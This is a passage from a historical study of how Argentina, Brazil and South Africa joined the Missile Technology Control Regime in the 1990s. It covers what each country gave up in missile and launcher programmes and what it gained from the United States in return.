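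Jordan suggested that the government may have used a decree rather than a law because it needed export controls quickly to enter several international regimes. He found that the decree had worked fairly well but had a serious gap. The regimes keep adding items to their lists, and in Argentina each addition needs a new executive act to take legal effect. Officials apply the latest lists anyway, but a court could not punish someone for exporting an item that the government had not yet formally added.

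The system did not require a vote in Congress, and any later president could have revoked it, but it has lasted. The licensing commission's guide, CONCESYMB's *Instructivo* (2025), still refers exporters to Decree 603/92.

In his announcement, Menem said the measure should "help extend markedly" Argentina's access to advanced technology. Argentina hoped for this, but no other government had promised it.

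### The American policy of September 1993

On 27 September 1993, after Argentina was invited to join the regime but before it was admitted, President Clinton set out the US conditions for new members. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) required them to subscribe to international non-proliferation standards, enforce effective export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs", though it did not define "offensive".

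Argentina had given up its missile and had an export-control system that the members approved of, but its record on international standards was less complete. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America took effect for Argentina in January 1994, and Argentina ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1995. Argentina had joined the MTCR before both dates, so Washington must have been satisfied with the direction of Argentine policy and did not insist that it complete the ratifications first.

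Under Clinton's policy, the United States would not support countries outside the regime in developing or buying launchers. It would "not encourage" new launcher programmes by members either, because they raised doubts about proliferation and economic viability, but it would consider exports of controlled items for members' peaceful launch programmes case by case.

The policy also kept a strong presumption against exporting complete launchers or their major components to any country. A member might therefore get materials, test equipment and smaller parts, but was unlikely to get a rocket stage or a large engine.

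Argentina had no launcher programme in 1993, so any it started would count as "new", and Washington did not encourage new programmes. The policy did not forbid them, and the published conditions for Argentina's entry did not mention launchers. Argentine officials had not understood adherence as a promise not to develop one. On 23 August 1991, five days before Argentina formally applied, CONAE's president said that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico would begin technical studies for a satellite launcher.

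Press reports collected by Ozga suggest that the administration had considered offering better terms. In August 1993, National Security Council officials recommended relaxing controls on space technology for members to attract more countries to the regime. Several senators objected that new members could then export missile technology under the guise of launcher technology.

A September draft of Clinton's policy would reportedly have made a country eligible to acquire launcher technology, under safeguards, if it accepted the MTCR, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This was close to the bargain Chow had rejected in his study for the Pentagon. In the final policy, Clinton promised only to review whether safeguards could reduce the risk of misuse.

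Ozga nonetheless described the policy as giving members increased access to missile technology. That is fair if members are compared with countries outside the regime, whose launchers the United States would not support at all. But a promise to consider an application is of little use to a government deciding whether to spend years building a rocket. The policy also came too late to persuade Argentina to give anything up, since Busso dates the last shipment of Condor parts to the day Clinton announced the policy.

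### What Argentina received

The first benefit was cooperation on satellites. Menem's science secretary, Raúl Matera, negotiated a memorandum with NASA on a scientific satellite, the SAC-B, between 21 and 23 May 1991, a week before Menem signed the decree that ended the Condor. In August CONAE and NASA signed a general agreement on the peaceful use of space and another on developing the satellite, Argentina's first.

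These agreements almost certainly depended on the missile's cancellation, since American diplomats had refused in September 1990 to go ahead with a joint satellite until Argentina settled the question of the Condor. Busso records that the old space commission already had a memorandum with NASA for such a satellite at that time. Part of what Argentina gained in 1991 was therefore cooperation that Washington had threatened to withdraw.

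The Air Force got American attack jets. On 1 May 1992 its commander, Brigadier José Juliá, announced the purchase of 40 A-4M Skyhawks, a version of the jet Argentine pilots had flown in the Falklands war. In July 1994 the defence ministry hired Lockheed Martin to refurbish Skyhawks at the military aircraft factory in Córdoba, the province that had lost the missile plant. A second contract extended the work to 2005.

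No published agreement connects the aircraft sale to the Condor. A connection is likely, because in 1990 the head of the US Air Force had made ending the missile a condition for any other talks. If the sale was a reward, it went to the Argentine Air Force while its officers were still hiding the missile's guidance equipment. The sale may have been meant to reconcile them to losing the missile.

The most important written commitment was a memorandum on the "transfer and protection of strategic technology", which Argentina and the United States signed in Buenos Aires on 12 February 1993. It allowed Argentina to buy from the United States advanced computers, nuclear technology and guidance systems for aircraft. In return, Argentina agreed to control both the technology it bought and the technology it developed. An American official told the *New York Times* that the agreement showed that "this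 country is reliable and responsible".

That same month, Ambassador Terence Todman was asking Argentina to hand over the Condor's guidance computers and their software. The United States was prepared to sell Argentina one kind of guidance system while trying to remove another from the Air Force's control. The two policies were consistent, since a licence lets the seller's government know where a system goes and attach conditions to its use.

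The State Department published the nine-page memorandum in its official series of treaties and other international acts as *Technology transfer* (1999). Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists it as an executive agreement, which a president can make without a Senate vote.

Busso explains that it gave Argentina favourable treatment for American exports of strategic technology, as a step towards the status of a country cooperating with COCOM. COCOM was the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its members dissolved it in March 1994, so that status soon lost its value.

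Argentina's political standing is harder to trace to a single cause. Lawrence Eagleburger, the US deputy secretary of state, met foreign minister Guido Di Tella on 4 June 1991 to congratulate Menem on his decision, and President Bush praised it publicly in November. Two years later the *New York Times* called Argentina the closest ally of the United States in South America. The newspaper cited the end of the Condor, Argentina's nuclear policy and its support for the coalition against Iraq as reasons.

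Kiernan (1996), in *Christopher Cites Accords as Sign of Close U.S.-Argentine Ties*, reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher welcomed new agreements on space and nuclear energy during a visit in February 1996. Kiernan worked for the US government's information service, which had good reason to present the relationship warmly. Still, the agreements came more than two years after Argentina's admission, which shows that the cooperation continued after Washington had the missile.

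Domingo Cavallo had most wanted help with the economy. Busso concludes that the changes in Argentina's foreign and security policy helped win American support for its economic reforms. In April 1993 Argentina completed a debt agreement with its banks under the Brady Plan, an American scheme for reducing the debts of developing countries. Mexico, which had no missile to give up, had made a similar agreement three years earlier. The Condor could have prevented Argentina's deal, as Cavallo feared, but cancelling the missile does not by itself explain the deal.

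### Could Argentina have enforced the bargain?

| Benefit | Date | What Argentina had done by then | Could the United States withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA agreements | May and August 1991 | Announced the missile's end; surrendered no hardware | Yes, by ending the joint work |
| Skyhawk aircraft | Announced May 1992 | Introduced export controls; surrendered no hardware | Yes before delivery; afterwards only parts and servicing |
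| Technology memorandum | February 1993 | Sent the first shipment; guidance equipment still hidden | Yes in practice, by refusing licences |
| MTCR membership | Late 1993 | Sent the second shipment | Hardly, because decisions need every member's consent |
| Help with a launcher | Never promised | | |

The foreign ministry had chosen to dismantle first and negotiate benefits afterwards, but the exchange was more gradual in practice, and the United States made three of its main concessions before the last shipment left. The United States took little risk in doing so, because it could withdraw nearly everything it gave at that stage. Argentina, which could not get its motors back, would have had no court to appeal to and no missile programme to threaten to resume if Washington had later refused to license a computer or dropped a joint satellite.

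Once Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the other members could not easily remove it without its agreement. Membership also gave it better protection from American sanctions.

Argentina was also counting on future benefits. In September 1993 Oscar Camilión, who had replaced González as defence minister, told the Los Angeles Times that the country would need telecommunications equipment, satellites and supercomputers. He admitted they were not yet indispensable but had no doubt they would be by the end of the decade. By then American officials might no longer feel they owed Argentina anything for a missile it had given up in 1993. Camilión was also asking only for the right to buy this technology, so Argentina would still have to pay for it, as it had paid for the Skyhawks and for shipping the Condor to Spain.

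By hiding the guidance equipment, the officers accidentally gave their government some leverage, because for eight months after the first shipment Argentina still had equipment that Washington badly wanted. There is no sign that Argentina used this leverage to ask for a written promise on launchers. It was hardly in a position to do so, because Menem had already assured Bush that the programme was dead, and holding out for concessions would have confirmed American suspicions that it was not.

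Argentina received no guarantee of help with a launcher. The NASA agreements covered satellites, and the guidance systems in the memorandum were for aircraft. The regime's rules gave members no right to technology, and Clinton's policy offered only case-by-case review.

### Trust regained, or everything for nothing

Andrés Cisneros, who had negotiated the missile's disposal with Spain as a senior foreign ministry official, defended the policy as a way to restore trust. In his dispute with Alfonsín in 1997, he said that the secret project had put Argentina "among proliferant nations" in the name of sovereignty. On this view, the hardware was a liability, and giving it up without bargaining was worth more than any concession Argentina could have got for it, because a country that demands concessions for good behaviour does not seem trustworthy. Blinder, who criticises the policy in other respects,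 agrees that the cancellation and other policies won the confidence of the great powers.

By the end of 1994 Argentina had a satellite programme with NASA, access to American technology that it had not had before, a contract for the aircraft factory and a seat in the regime. The missile it gave up had no working guidance system and no customers left. Argentine critics are therefore wrong to say that the country gave everything in exchange for nothing (*todo a cambio de nada*).

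The critics have a stronger case about the factory at Falda del Carmen. It could make large solid-fuel motors, the part of the Condor most useful for a launcher, and Argentina received nothing to replace them. Brazil later joined the regime and kept its launcher programme, so the rules did not require such a sacrifice from every applicant. Argentina might have got better terms if it had agreed to surrender the factory's equipment only in return for a written understanding about civil rockets. It would have had to do this before it shipped the motors to Spain, and Washington would have had to believe the Argentine Air Force. Washington did not, and by 1993 the government cared more about its creditors than about its rockets.

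Busso, writing during Menem's second term, judged that the government had weighed the costs correctly and that the gains seemed to outweigh the losses, although Washington had offered it no other options. She expected the new trust to allow joint work on peaceful space technology, but said the extent of that work would depend on Argentina's continued good conduct and on US political will.

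## Brazil: admission with the launcher kept

Brazil joined the MTCR in October 1995, almost two years after Argentina. It gave up a series of ballistic missile projects but kept the satellite launcher it was developing, although the missiles and the launcher came from the same family of rockets.

### One family of rockets

Brazil began developing its Sonda sounding rockets in the 1960s with American help. In 1979 it started a programme to build its own satellites, a launch centre at Alcântara near the equator, and a launcher, the VLS (*Veículo Lançador de Satélites*). Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, describes how the engineers based the VLS on the Sondas, and how two Brazilian firms used the same technology for ballistic missiles in the mid-1980s. Avibras worked on the SS series and Orbita on the MB/EE series. All these rockets burned solid propellant. Bowen gives these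 figures:

| Rocket | Purpose | Payload | Height or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonda-2 | Research | Under 70 kg | 50 to 100 km high |
| Sonda-3 | Research | 50 to 150 kg | 200 to 650 km high |
| Sonda-4 | Research | 300 to 500 kg | 700 to 1,000 km high |
| VLS | Satellite launcher | 200 kg | Orbit at 750 km |
| SS-150 | Missile (Avibras) | Not given | 150 km range |
| SS-300 | Missile (Avibras) | 1,000 kg | 300 km range |
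| SS-600 | Missile (Avibras) | 500 kg | 600 km range |
| SS-1,000 | Missile (Avibras) | Up to 1,000 kg | 1,000 km range |
| MB/EE-150 | Missile (Orbita) | 500 kg | 150 km range |
| MB/EE-350, -600 and -1,000 | Missiles (Orbita) | Up to 500 kg | 350, 600 and 1,000 km range |

A rocket that can climb straight up to a given height can travel roughly twice that distance if launched at 45 degrees, so the research rockets' heights are not directly comparable with the missiles' ranges. If the Sonda-4 could lift 500 kg to 700 km, it could have carried the same load about 1,400 km, further than any of the missiles. FAS's *Brazil*, a 1996 profile, puts the figure at only 600 km, but either figure places the rocket in Category I.

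FAS also estimated that the VLS, which weighed about 50 tonnes, could carry 500 kg some 10,000 km as a missile. This is plausible, because that range requires a speed of about 7.2 km/s, not much less than orbital speed. But there is no good evidence that Brazil had a heat shield for a warhead re-entering the atmosphere at that speed.

The military ran Brazil's space programme. The chief of staff of the armed forces chaired COBAE, the commission in charge of it, and an Air Force technical centre developed the VLS. The Brazilian company Avibras sold Iraq Astros-2 artillery rockets, also based on Sonda technology, during the Iran-Iraq War, and Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds. Libya reportedly offered Brazil a $2 billion arms package in return for help with missiles.

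The greatest worry was that the VLS might carry a nuclear warhead. Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* cites Brazilian press reports from 1983 that the VLS was meant as a way to deliver one. In 1990 President Fernando Collor revealed that Brazil had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil Missile Milestones*. The press reports are weak evidence of what the engineers intended, but Collor's disclosure made the suspicion reasonable.

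### How the embargo worked

Brazil's VLS launcher was a public programme that expected to buy many of its parts openly, whereas much of the Condor II's supply network had operated in secret. MTCR members could therefore obstruct the VLS by refusing export licences. In a confidential cable to its Washington embassy in August 1990, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1990) said the original design had relied on French and American parts because Brazil lacked the money and specialists to make everything itself. It added that since the MTCR's creation, American officials had watched for and stopped Brazilian attempts to buy materials and advice.

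The VLS engineers therefore had to develop the rocket's electronic and inertial components, engine controls and casing materials themselves. The ministry now expected the rocket at the end of 1993 instead of 1989. It blamed the delay on both the embargo and repeated budget cuts, which had also delayed the satellites.

The embargo's best-known success concerned the Viking, the liquid-fuelled engine of the European Ariane rocket. In 1989 Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, was competing to launch two Brazilian satellites. To improve its bid, it offered Brazil Viking engines and the ability to manufacture them. The offer brought France, a founder of the regime, close to breaking the ban on exporting Category I plants.

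American officials feared that Brazil would pass the technology to countries such as Iraq or use it for a long-range nuclear missile of its own. The Bush administration pressed France to refuse, and France eventually did. *The Brazilian Bomb*, an August 1990 article by the Wisconsin Project, a US group that campaigns against proliferation, still treated the agreement as current. Speier, who had worked on missile proliferation at the Pentagon, dates the French withdrawal to the early 1990s.

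The Wisconsin Project compared the deal with one in India, which had learned from French engineers how to make the Viking engine and later hired Ariane to launch its satellites. It also said that French propulsion technology had contributed to India's Agni missile. The Viking's contribution is doubtful, because the Agni's first stage burned solid propellant. But the Indian case supports the article's point that Arianespace's partners could win launch contracts by offering rocket technology.

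The Viking engine would not have solved the launcher's main problem, which was guidance. The Condor II had the same problem. Bowen cites a 1992 US Defense Department study that found the Brazilian programme particularly limited in inertial navigation and vehicle control. Brazil would also have needed to design a different rocket to use the Viking, a large liquid engine, because all four stages of the VLS burned solid propellant.

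A launcher's guidance tolerances are looser than a missile's but still demanding. If the VLS released a satellite at 750 km about 2 per cent too slowly, or with its path tilted by about 5 degrees, the satellite would dip to about 150 km and soon burn up. The guidance system has to keep the errors of four successive stages within those limits.

Brazil tried several ways around the embargo. In August 1990 its Air Force wrote to American companies, asking them to launch a small satellite that was ready before the VLS and inviting them to supply inertial guidance systems and a navigation computer for Brazil's own rocket. The request for guidance parts suggests that Brazil had not abandoned the VLS, though FAS took its search for a foreign launch as a sign that it might have.

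Brazil also bought parts on the black market. Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, the manager of the VLS, had wanted to import a complete inertial platform, but the United States blocked the sale, according to FlightGlobal. The aviation journalist Tim Furniss reported that Ribeiro had admitted the black-market purchases to a Brazilian newspaper and said they had solved the problem. Bowen doubted the reports of black-market guidance technology because Brazil still had no complete system in 1996. Both accounts may be right, since Ribeiro said he had bought parts and software, and Argentina had also owned guidance equipment that it could not make work.

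American policy was inconsistent. In 1990 the United States let Brazil take back rocket casings that Brazil had sent there for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal. Speier may be referring to this case when he writes that the State Department approved technical services for the VLS on its own and later apologised to Congress.

At about the same time, the Pentagon blocked the export of equipment with no obvious connection to missiles. *MTCR* (2018), a blog post by a former American diplomat who helped create the regime, recounts how he persuaded Brazil's space institute to reopen a tender so that an American company could bid to supply satellite ground stations. The company won, but the Pentagon refused the export licence because antennas that could track a satellite might also follow a missile test. The diplomat thought this reasoning was technically wrong and spent months getting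 the decision reversed. He was a party to the dispute, but his account helps explain why Brazilian officials saw the restrictions as aimed at more than missiles.

### How Brasília read the restrictions

In late May 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, the US under-secretary of state for international security, led a mission to Brasília. The Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) reported that the talks had gone well and that the most delicate point was probably the relationship between the MTCR and Brazil's space programme. The ministry wanted the new understanding to produce "specific benefits", but accepted that Brazil would first have to ratify a nuclear safeguards agreement and pass a law on sensitive exports.

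Less than two weeks later, the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) sent home the text of a new US list of missile projects of concern. It named the Sonda-3, the Sonda-4, the VLS, the SS-300, the SS-1,000 and the MB/EE series, alongside projects in countries such as Iran, North Korea and South Africa. An American company needed an individual licence to export anything it knew a listed project would use. The list thus treated the launcher and the research rockets the same way as the missiles. A special note praised Brazil's progress on non-proliferation, but repeated that US policy allowed no exports for any Brazilian missile or launcher.

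Barbara Tobias, an American science counsellor in Brasília, told the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) that the June list resulted from a dispute inside the US government and was partly a response to Congress. The archive dates the cable reporting this to 7 March, but 3 July is more likely because the cable discusses the June list. The Brazilians replied that the list was a unilateral American measure and not a requirement of the regime, since no other member had done the same. They thought the special note had no practical effect. Ricúpero (1992), the ambassador in Washington, proposed in *Cable from Ambassador Ricúpero to Brazilian Foreign Ministry* that Collor express Brazil's "disappointment" directly to President Bush.

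On 15 April 1993, Brazilian diplomats spoke with Robert Einhorn, the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for non-proliferation. According to *Cable from Brazilian Ambassador Ricupero to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry* (Ricupero, 1993), Einhorn argued that the launcher would never pay for itself and that several similar countries had dropped the idea. The Brazilians answered that the launcher was a long-term commitment with the full support of society.

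Einhorn welcomed Brazil's plans to join the regime and create a civilian space agency, but said neither would entitle it to launcher technology. He also contrasted Brazil's slowness with Argentina's progress. The cable records no demand that Brazil give up the VLS as a condition of entry. Brazilian diplomats wrote the cable, but they had no reason to hide such a demand from their own ministry.

Brazil had a commercial reason to join even without a promise of technology. Rockets launched near the equator can carry more, and the American company Lockheed wanted to launch satellites from Alcântara on Russian Proton rockets. Ricupero (1993), in *Cable Ambassador Ricupero to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry*, reported that the State Department had at first strongly opposed the plan, but that one of its officials had since reportedly told Lockheed that Brazil's willingness to observe the MTCR's rules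 would make space projects much easier. A reply to that cable, archived under Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1996) though it must date from 1993, adds that Lockheed's representative thought foreigners could use Alcântara only if Brazil adhered to the regime.

### A civilian agency and a law

Collor had told Bush in October 1991 that he would create a civilian space agency. Brazil did so only in February 1994, under President Itamar Franco. The new Brazilian Space Agency replaced COBAE and, according to *Missile Developments*, was connected directly to the president's office. In the same month, Brazil said that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines and hoped to join.

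The reform reduced but did not end the military's role. The Air Force's institute kept developing the VLS, and in August 1994 the new agency and the Air Force ministry were still studying how foreigners might use Alcântara. The agency's president told the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1994) that he was trying to give it a clearly civilian character. NASA helped him by launching more than 30 research rockets from Alcântara with the agency that year. FAS reported that the State Department was unhappy about this, while NASA believed such cooperation could persuade countries to accept the regime's rules.

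The export law took longest. A letter from the NRC shows that Brazil's government sent a bill to Congress on 7 February 1992, two months before President Menem issued Argentina's controls by decree. The Brazilian Senate passed Law 9112 on 5 October 1995, and President Fernando Henrique Cardoso signed it on 10 October, according to a US embassy cable published by the New Zealand site Scoop. The two-page law created a commission of several ministries to control exports of military and dual-use goods and services, and set penalties ranging from warnings and fines to prison.

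*The Discussion in the Brazilian National Congress of the Brazil-USA Agreement* (Monserrat Filho and Leister, 2001) records that opposition politicians later described the law as a result of long negotiations with the United States. Senator Hugo Napoleão, who welcomed the law, said it would let Brazil acquire sensitive technology from abroad.

In a declaration on 18 August 1995, Cardoso had said that Brazil neither had nor intended to make or trade long-range military missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. He added that it would go on developing space technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". Brazil wanted the regime to treat its launcher as separate from the missiles it would give up.

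### Russian technology and the waiver

Russia was the main supplier outside the regime. Twelve Russian scientists worked on propellant for three of the VLS's stages in 1993, according to a press report listed in the Wisconsin Project's *Russia*. In May 1995 the Clinton administration formally determined that Russia had transferred advanced missile technology to Brazil. US law required sanctions against those involved, but the administration waived them. Bowen says the waiver was part of the American effort to bring Brazil into the regime as a full member.

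The timing supports him, since Washington made this concession before Cardoso's declaration and four months before the export law passed. Sanctions would have punished Brazil for buying launcher technology just as its government was asking Congress to accept the regime's rules, and they could have strengthened Brazilians who considered those rules unfair. Washington waived them to get Brazil to control its exports in future.

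Washington also wanted Russia in the regime. Russia joined in 1995, as Brazil did, and sanctions would have applied to Russian sellers too. Speier, who opposed the waiver, wrote that it prepared the way for both countries to join. The waiver is therefore good evidence that Washington wanted Brazil as a member, but not that Washington would have granted one for Brazil alone.

### Admission in Bonn

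The members admitted Brazil on 11 October 1995, the day after Cardoso signed the law. The MTCR's public statement on the Bonn meeting (1995) covered the admission in one sentence and listed no conditions. Bowen reports that the members required Brazil to have terminated the SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1,000, but did not require it to give up the VLS.

The three missiles were those in Avibras's series that reached the regime's range threshold. The SS-150 was not on the list. Brazil lost little by ending them because its projects had mostly stalled, whereas Argentina gave up a working factory. FAS knew of no operational flight test of the longer-range Avibras versions. Orbita had gone out of business in 1991, and although its MB/EE-150 was officially still in development in 1995, none of its missiles had reached production. No source describes shipments like those that removed Argentina's motors,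 or a foreign power checking a list of parts.

### Why Brazil could keep it

Bowen's reasons for Brazil's change of policy include civilian rule, better relations with Argentina, the end of the Condor II, the launcher's need for foreign technology, and Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. These explain why Brazil wanted to join. There is no public record of why the other members let it keep the launcher, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they and Brazil did.

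Speier attributed Brazil's admission with its launcher to political influence. He complained of an "astonishingly strong Brazil lobby" in the US government and argued that Clinton's 1993 policy, under which the United States asked new members to give up only "offensive" missiles, benefited Brazil alone. The waiver shows that Washington was willing to make exceptions to admit Brazil. Speier, a committed opponent of the 1993 policy, inferred that it was written for Brazil, but the policy did not name Brazil, and officials were then looking for ways to attract more countries.

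Brazil probably had more bargaining power than Argentina. It was a large arms exporter with customers in the Middle East, and as long as it stayed outside the regime it could sell them missile technology without breaking a commitment to the members. Argentina had no comparable trade to bargain with, and by then it had no partners or money. No document shows an American official making this comparison, but it fits how each government behaved. Argentina surrendered its hardware before negotiating benefits, while Brazil told Einhorn that the launcher was not up for discussion.

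The Russian sales are well documented, but there is less evidence of how they affected the American decision. They showed that Brazil could get around the embargo, which made it less likely that the United States could end the VLS by waiting. But Brazil had not been able to complete its guidance system with Russian help or black-market parts, so it still had a reason to seek the members' approval, and both sides could gain from a compromise.

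Civilian control only partly explains why Brazil kept its launcher. Brazil's new civilian agency made the launcher easier to defend as a peaceful project, but the Air Force continued the work on it. Argentina had given its missile factory to a civilian agency, and Washington still insisted on removing the equipment.

Timing mattered more. Argentina had shipped most of its missile by the time Clinton announced the 1993 policy, and South Africa was already dismantling its launcher. Brazil had been slower at every stage, which Einhorn had criticised, and it still had its programme when the American terms eased. Speier reports that Argentine commentators asked whether their country should have been allowed to keep a launcher based on the Condor.

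Brazil also had separate missiles to give up. Once the test was whether a country had abandoned "offensive" missiles, Brazil could end the SS series and present the VLS as a civil rocket, which it had publicly been since 1979. Argentina could not do this convincingly, because the Condor II was itself the missile and the Air Force's claim that it was a satellite project had already lost credibility. This explanation is also an inference, but it doesn't assume a secret favour to Brazil, and it matches the condition the members are known to have set. The distinction was weak in engineering terms, as Speier objected, because the VLS was as close to a missile after October 1995 as it had been before.

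The members had agreed to tolerate the launcher but not to help with it. Bowen nonetheless expected membership to let Brazil import what the VLS needed, and British, French and German companies were possible suppliers. In February 1996 the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996) told its embassy that American fears about Brazilian missiles had largely disappeared. It thought the United States was still reluctant to encourage the programme, now because it did not want new competitors in the launch market.

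## South Africa: admission after giving up the launcher

South Africa joined the MTCR on 13 September 1995, four weeks before Brazil. It was the only one of the three newcomers that had flown a long-range missile, and it had to give up the most. The United States refused to back South Africa's membership unless it abandoned its satellite launcher, a condition not imposed on Brazil.

### From an Israeli missile to a commercial launcher

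South Africa began looking for a long-range missile in the mid-1970s, at about the time it started a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had little experience of large engines or inertial guidance, and UN arms embargoes kept most suppliers away, so it turned to Israel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Overview* cites a military memo of March 1975 about an Israeli offer to sell the Jericho-1, which had a range of 500 km. South Africa apparently preferred to build its own rockets from Israeli designs. In 1978 Armscor, the state arms corporation, founded Kentron, a subsidiary with 1,600 staff, to develop guided missiles.

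The result was the RSA series (for Republic of South Africa), four solid-fuelled designs. These figures come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Design Characteristics of South Africa's Ballistic Missiles and Rockets* (2011) and from Astronautix's *RSA-3*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of spaceflight:

| Rocket | Role | Payload | Range or orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-1 | Missile | 1,500 kg | 1,100 km |
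| RSA-2 | Missile | 1,500 kg | 1,900 km |
| RSA-3 | Satellite launcher | 330 kg | Orbit at 212 to 460 km |
| RSA-4 | Larger launcher, never finished | 700 kg | Orbit at 400 km |

The RSA-2 was meant to carry three times the Category I payload over six times the Category I range. It was a licensed copy of Israel's Jericho-2 missile, or close to one. Israel supplied the drawings and the ability to make the Jericho-2's ten-ton solid motors. South Africa used the motor of Israel's Shavit launcher for the first two stages of the RSA-3. A guidance section on top of the second stage aimed the third stage and set it spinning so that it held its direction while it burned.

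On 5 July 1989 Armscor launched what it called a booster rocket from the Overberg range, near the southern tip of Africa. It flew 1,450 km out to sea. American intelligence officials noticed that its exhaust plume closely resembled the Jericho-2's, and the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* calls it a South African version of that missile. One expert thought that the flight might have been an Israeli test. South Africa admitted a second flight in November 1990, and some accounts add a third.

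South Africa had designed its nuclear bombs for aircraft and did not yet know how to make a warhead light enough for a missile. When President F.W. de Klerk decided in November 1989 to dismantle the bombs, the missile lost its main purpose. The launcher project survived, although it too had begun as a military one. *South Africa's space programme* (2010), an academic history, describes the project as a secret programme to put spy satellites into orbit.

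The government now presented the launcher program as a business. In April 1992 it moved most of Armscor's companies into a new commercial group, Denel, and by June it was reportedly planning to sell satellite launches within three years. Houwteq, the company that developed the RSA-3, printed a sales brochure for the RSA-4, which it offered for launching groups of satellites into medium orbits. According to Astronautix, the RSA-4's new first stage was comparable to that of the American Peacekeeper, an intercontinental nuclear missile, and the rocket could have delivered a 700 kg warhead anywhere on earth.

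In October 1992 the propellant maker Somchem invited journalists to watch it test a motor for the commercial programme. Press reports gave the thrust as 50 tons, and the company expected the motor to burn for 50 seconds. These figures imply a total impulse of about 25 million newton-seconds, more than 20 times the Category I threshold. At an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, that takes nearly ten tonnes of propellant, which would make the motor about the same size as the Jericho-2's.

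### The first offer and its withdrawal

In the autumn of 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Armscor for importing missile technology from Israel. For two years American firms could not get licences to sell Armscor controlled goods, and the US government would not sign contracts with it or allow its products into the country. President George H. W. Bush did not sanction Israel, the seller, because he wanted it to attend the Madrid peace conference. Israel agreed to control its missile exports, and by January 1992 had announced that it would stop working with South Africa on ballistic missiles.

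Henry Sokolski, who headed the Pentagon's non-proliferation policy office, wrote the fullest account of the American side in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993). He recalled that the State Department expected no trouble because it thought South Africa was already so heavily sanctioned that one more sanction would make no difference. The department was wrong, because Bush had lifted most of the anti-apartheid sanctions in July, though not the arms embargo, and wanted other countries to follow.

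South Africa's ambassador, Harry Schwartz, protested that the rocket was peaceful. Within 48 hours de Klerk telephoned Bush, who had known nothing about the sanctions and was annoyed to learn of them. Reginald Bartholomew, the under-secretary of state responsible, then hurriedly offered Schwartz a deal. The United States would lift the sanctions if South Africa built only "peaceful" launchers, accepted some form of inspection, renounced military missiles and followed the MTCR's export rules.

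Bartholomew had not consulted the Pentagon or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and officials at both objected. Sokolski, like Chow, thought inspectors could not prevent a launcher from being used as a missile. He argued that a crew could reprogram a launcher within hours to attack a target. This was an exaggeration, since the crew would also need a warhead that could survive re-entry. But South Africa had derived its launcher from a missile, so it had less to learn than most countries with space programmes.

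Sokolski also objected that the launcher would probably lose money, and he thought South Africa would then try to recover its costs by selling rocket technology to states such as Iran, Iraq or Libya. He believed that if Washington could hold South African officials to their claim that the project was a business, the project would collapse without inspectors.

He circulated a memo at the State Department and found allies among the officials responsible for South Africa, who disliked doing favours for an outgoing white minority government. After two interagency meetings, the administration withdrew Bartholomew's offer and sent Sokolski, Richard Clarke of the State Department and Brad Gordon of the arms control agency to Cape Town.

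### The Cape Town talks

The two-day talks probably took place around the beginning of 1992. Sokolski gives no date, but in February of that year South African security sources were complaining to the *Cape Times* that Washington wanted them to abandon the satellite launcher.

On the first morning the Americans set out their new terms. The sanctions would stay until South Africa stopped importing missile technology and controlled its own exports. The United States would support its entry to the MTCR only if it gave up the launcher. Schwartz, who had heard the opposite in Washington, said South Africa would not stop. Others on his side said they had invested too much to give up.

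That evening the foreign minister, Pik Botha, came to dinner and asked what South Africa would get in return. Clarke said that it would join "the family of nations" and the MTCR. Botha was unimpressed, because many workers would lose their jobs. Sokolski then offered him up to a billion dollars and more than a thousand trained engineers. Botha was interested until Sokolski explained that he meant the money and engineers already committed to the rocket, which South Africa could use for something else if it cancelled the project.

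By Sokolski's account, the members of parliament at the table were shocked. They had believed the launcher would make money, and one complained to Botha that it was costing money the country did not have. RAND, the research organisation, later briefed the government on the economics of launchers, and the government announced that it would stop subsidising the project. The project's managers spent about a year looking for customers in Europe and found almost none.

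### Would the launcher have lost money?

The briefing drew on Brian Chow's study for Sokolski's office. Chow analysed Brazil's case, because Brazil had released figures on its costs, and then applied the results to South Africa. He assumed, generously in his view, that Brazil would win four small launches a year at about $5 million each, bringing in $20 million a year. At the 30 per cent rate he used for a programme with licensed foreign technology, $6 million of that would be left each year to repay the $89 million Brazil still needed to spend on its small launcher. Most of the income would arrive years after the spending, so it would be worth less. He calculated that Brazil would recover about 35 per cent of its further investment and lose about $50 million at 1992 prices.

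A larger rocket, able to launch the communications satellites that bring in most of the revenue, would lose about $250 million if Brazil could license foreign technology and $850 million if it had to develop everything itself, more than the smaller rocket would lose. These estimates were based on the assumption that customers would trust the rocket from the start, but early American small launchers needed an average of 57 flights to reach a 75 per cent success rate. At four launches a year, that would take 14 years.

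Chow thought South Africa would do worse than Brazil because it had invested less and would have to spend more to finish. It also could not spread the cost by exporting missiles, since it wanted to join the MTCR. The comparison with Brazil is the weakest part of his case. South Africa had bought much of its design from Israel and had flown large rockets, while Brazil still had no complete guidance system. The *Mail & Guardian*, a South African newspaper, reported that the government had built Houwteq's plant with secret defence funds, perhaps 300 million rand, so an outsider could hardly know how much it had already spent. South Africa may well have been closer to a working launcher than Chow assumed.

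His main conclusion does not depend on that comparison. If there were four small launches a year on the market, even a finished launcher would earn very little. At $6 million a year, repaying the billion dollars Sokolski mentioned at dinner would take more than 160 years.

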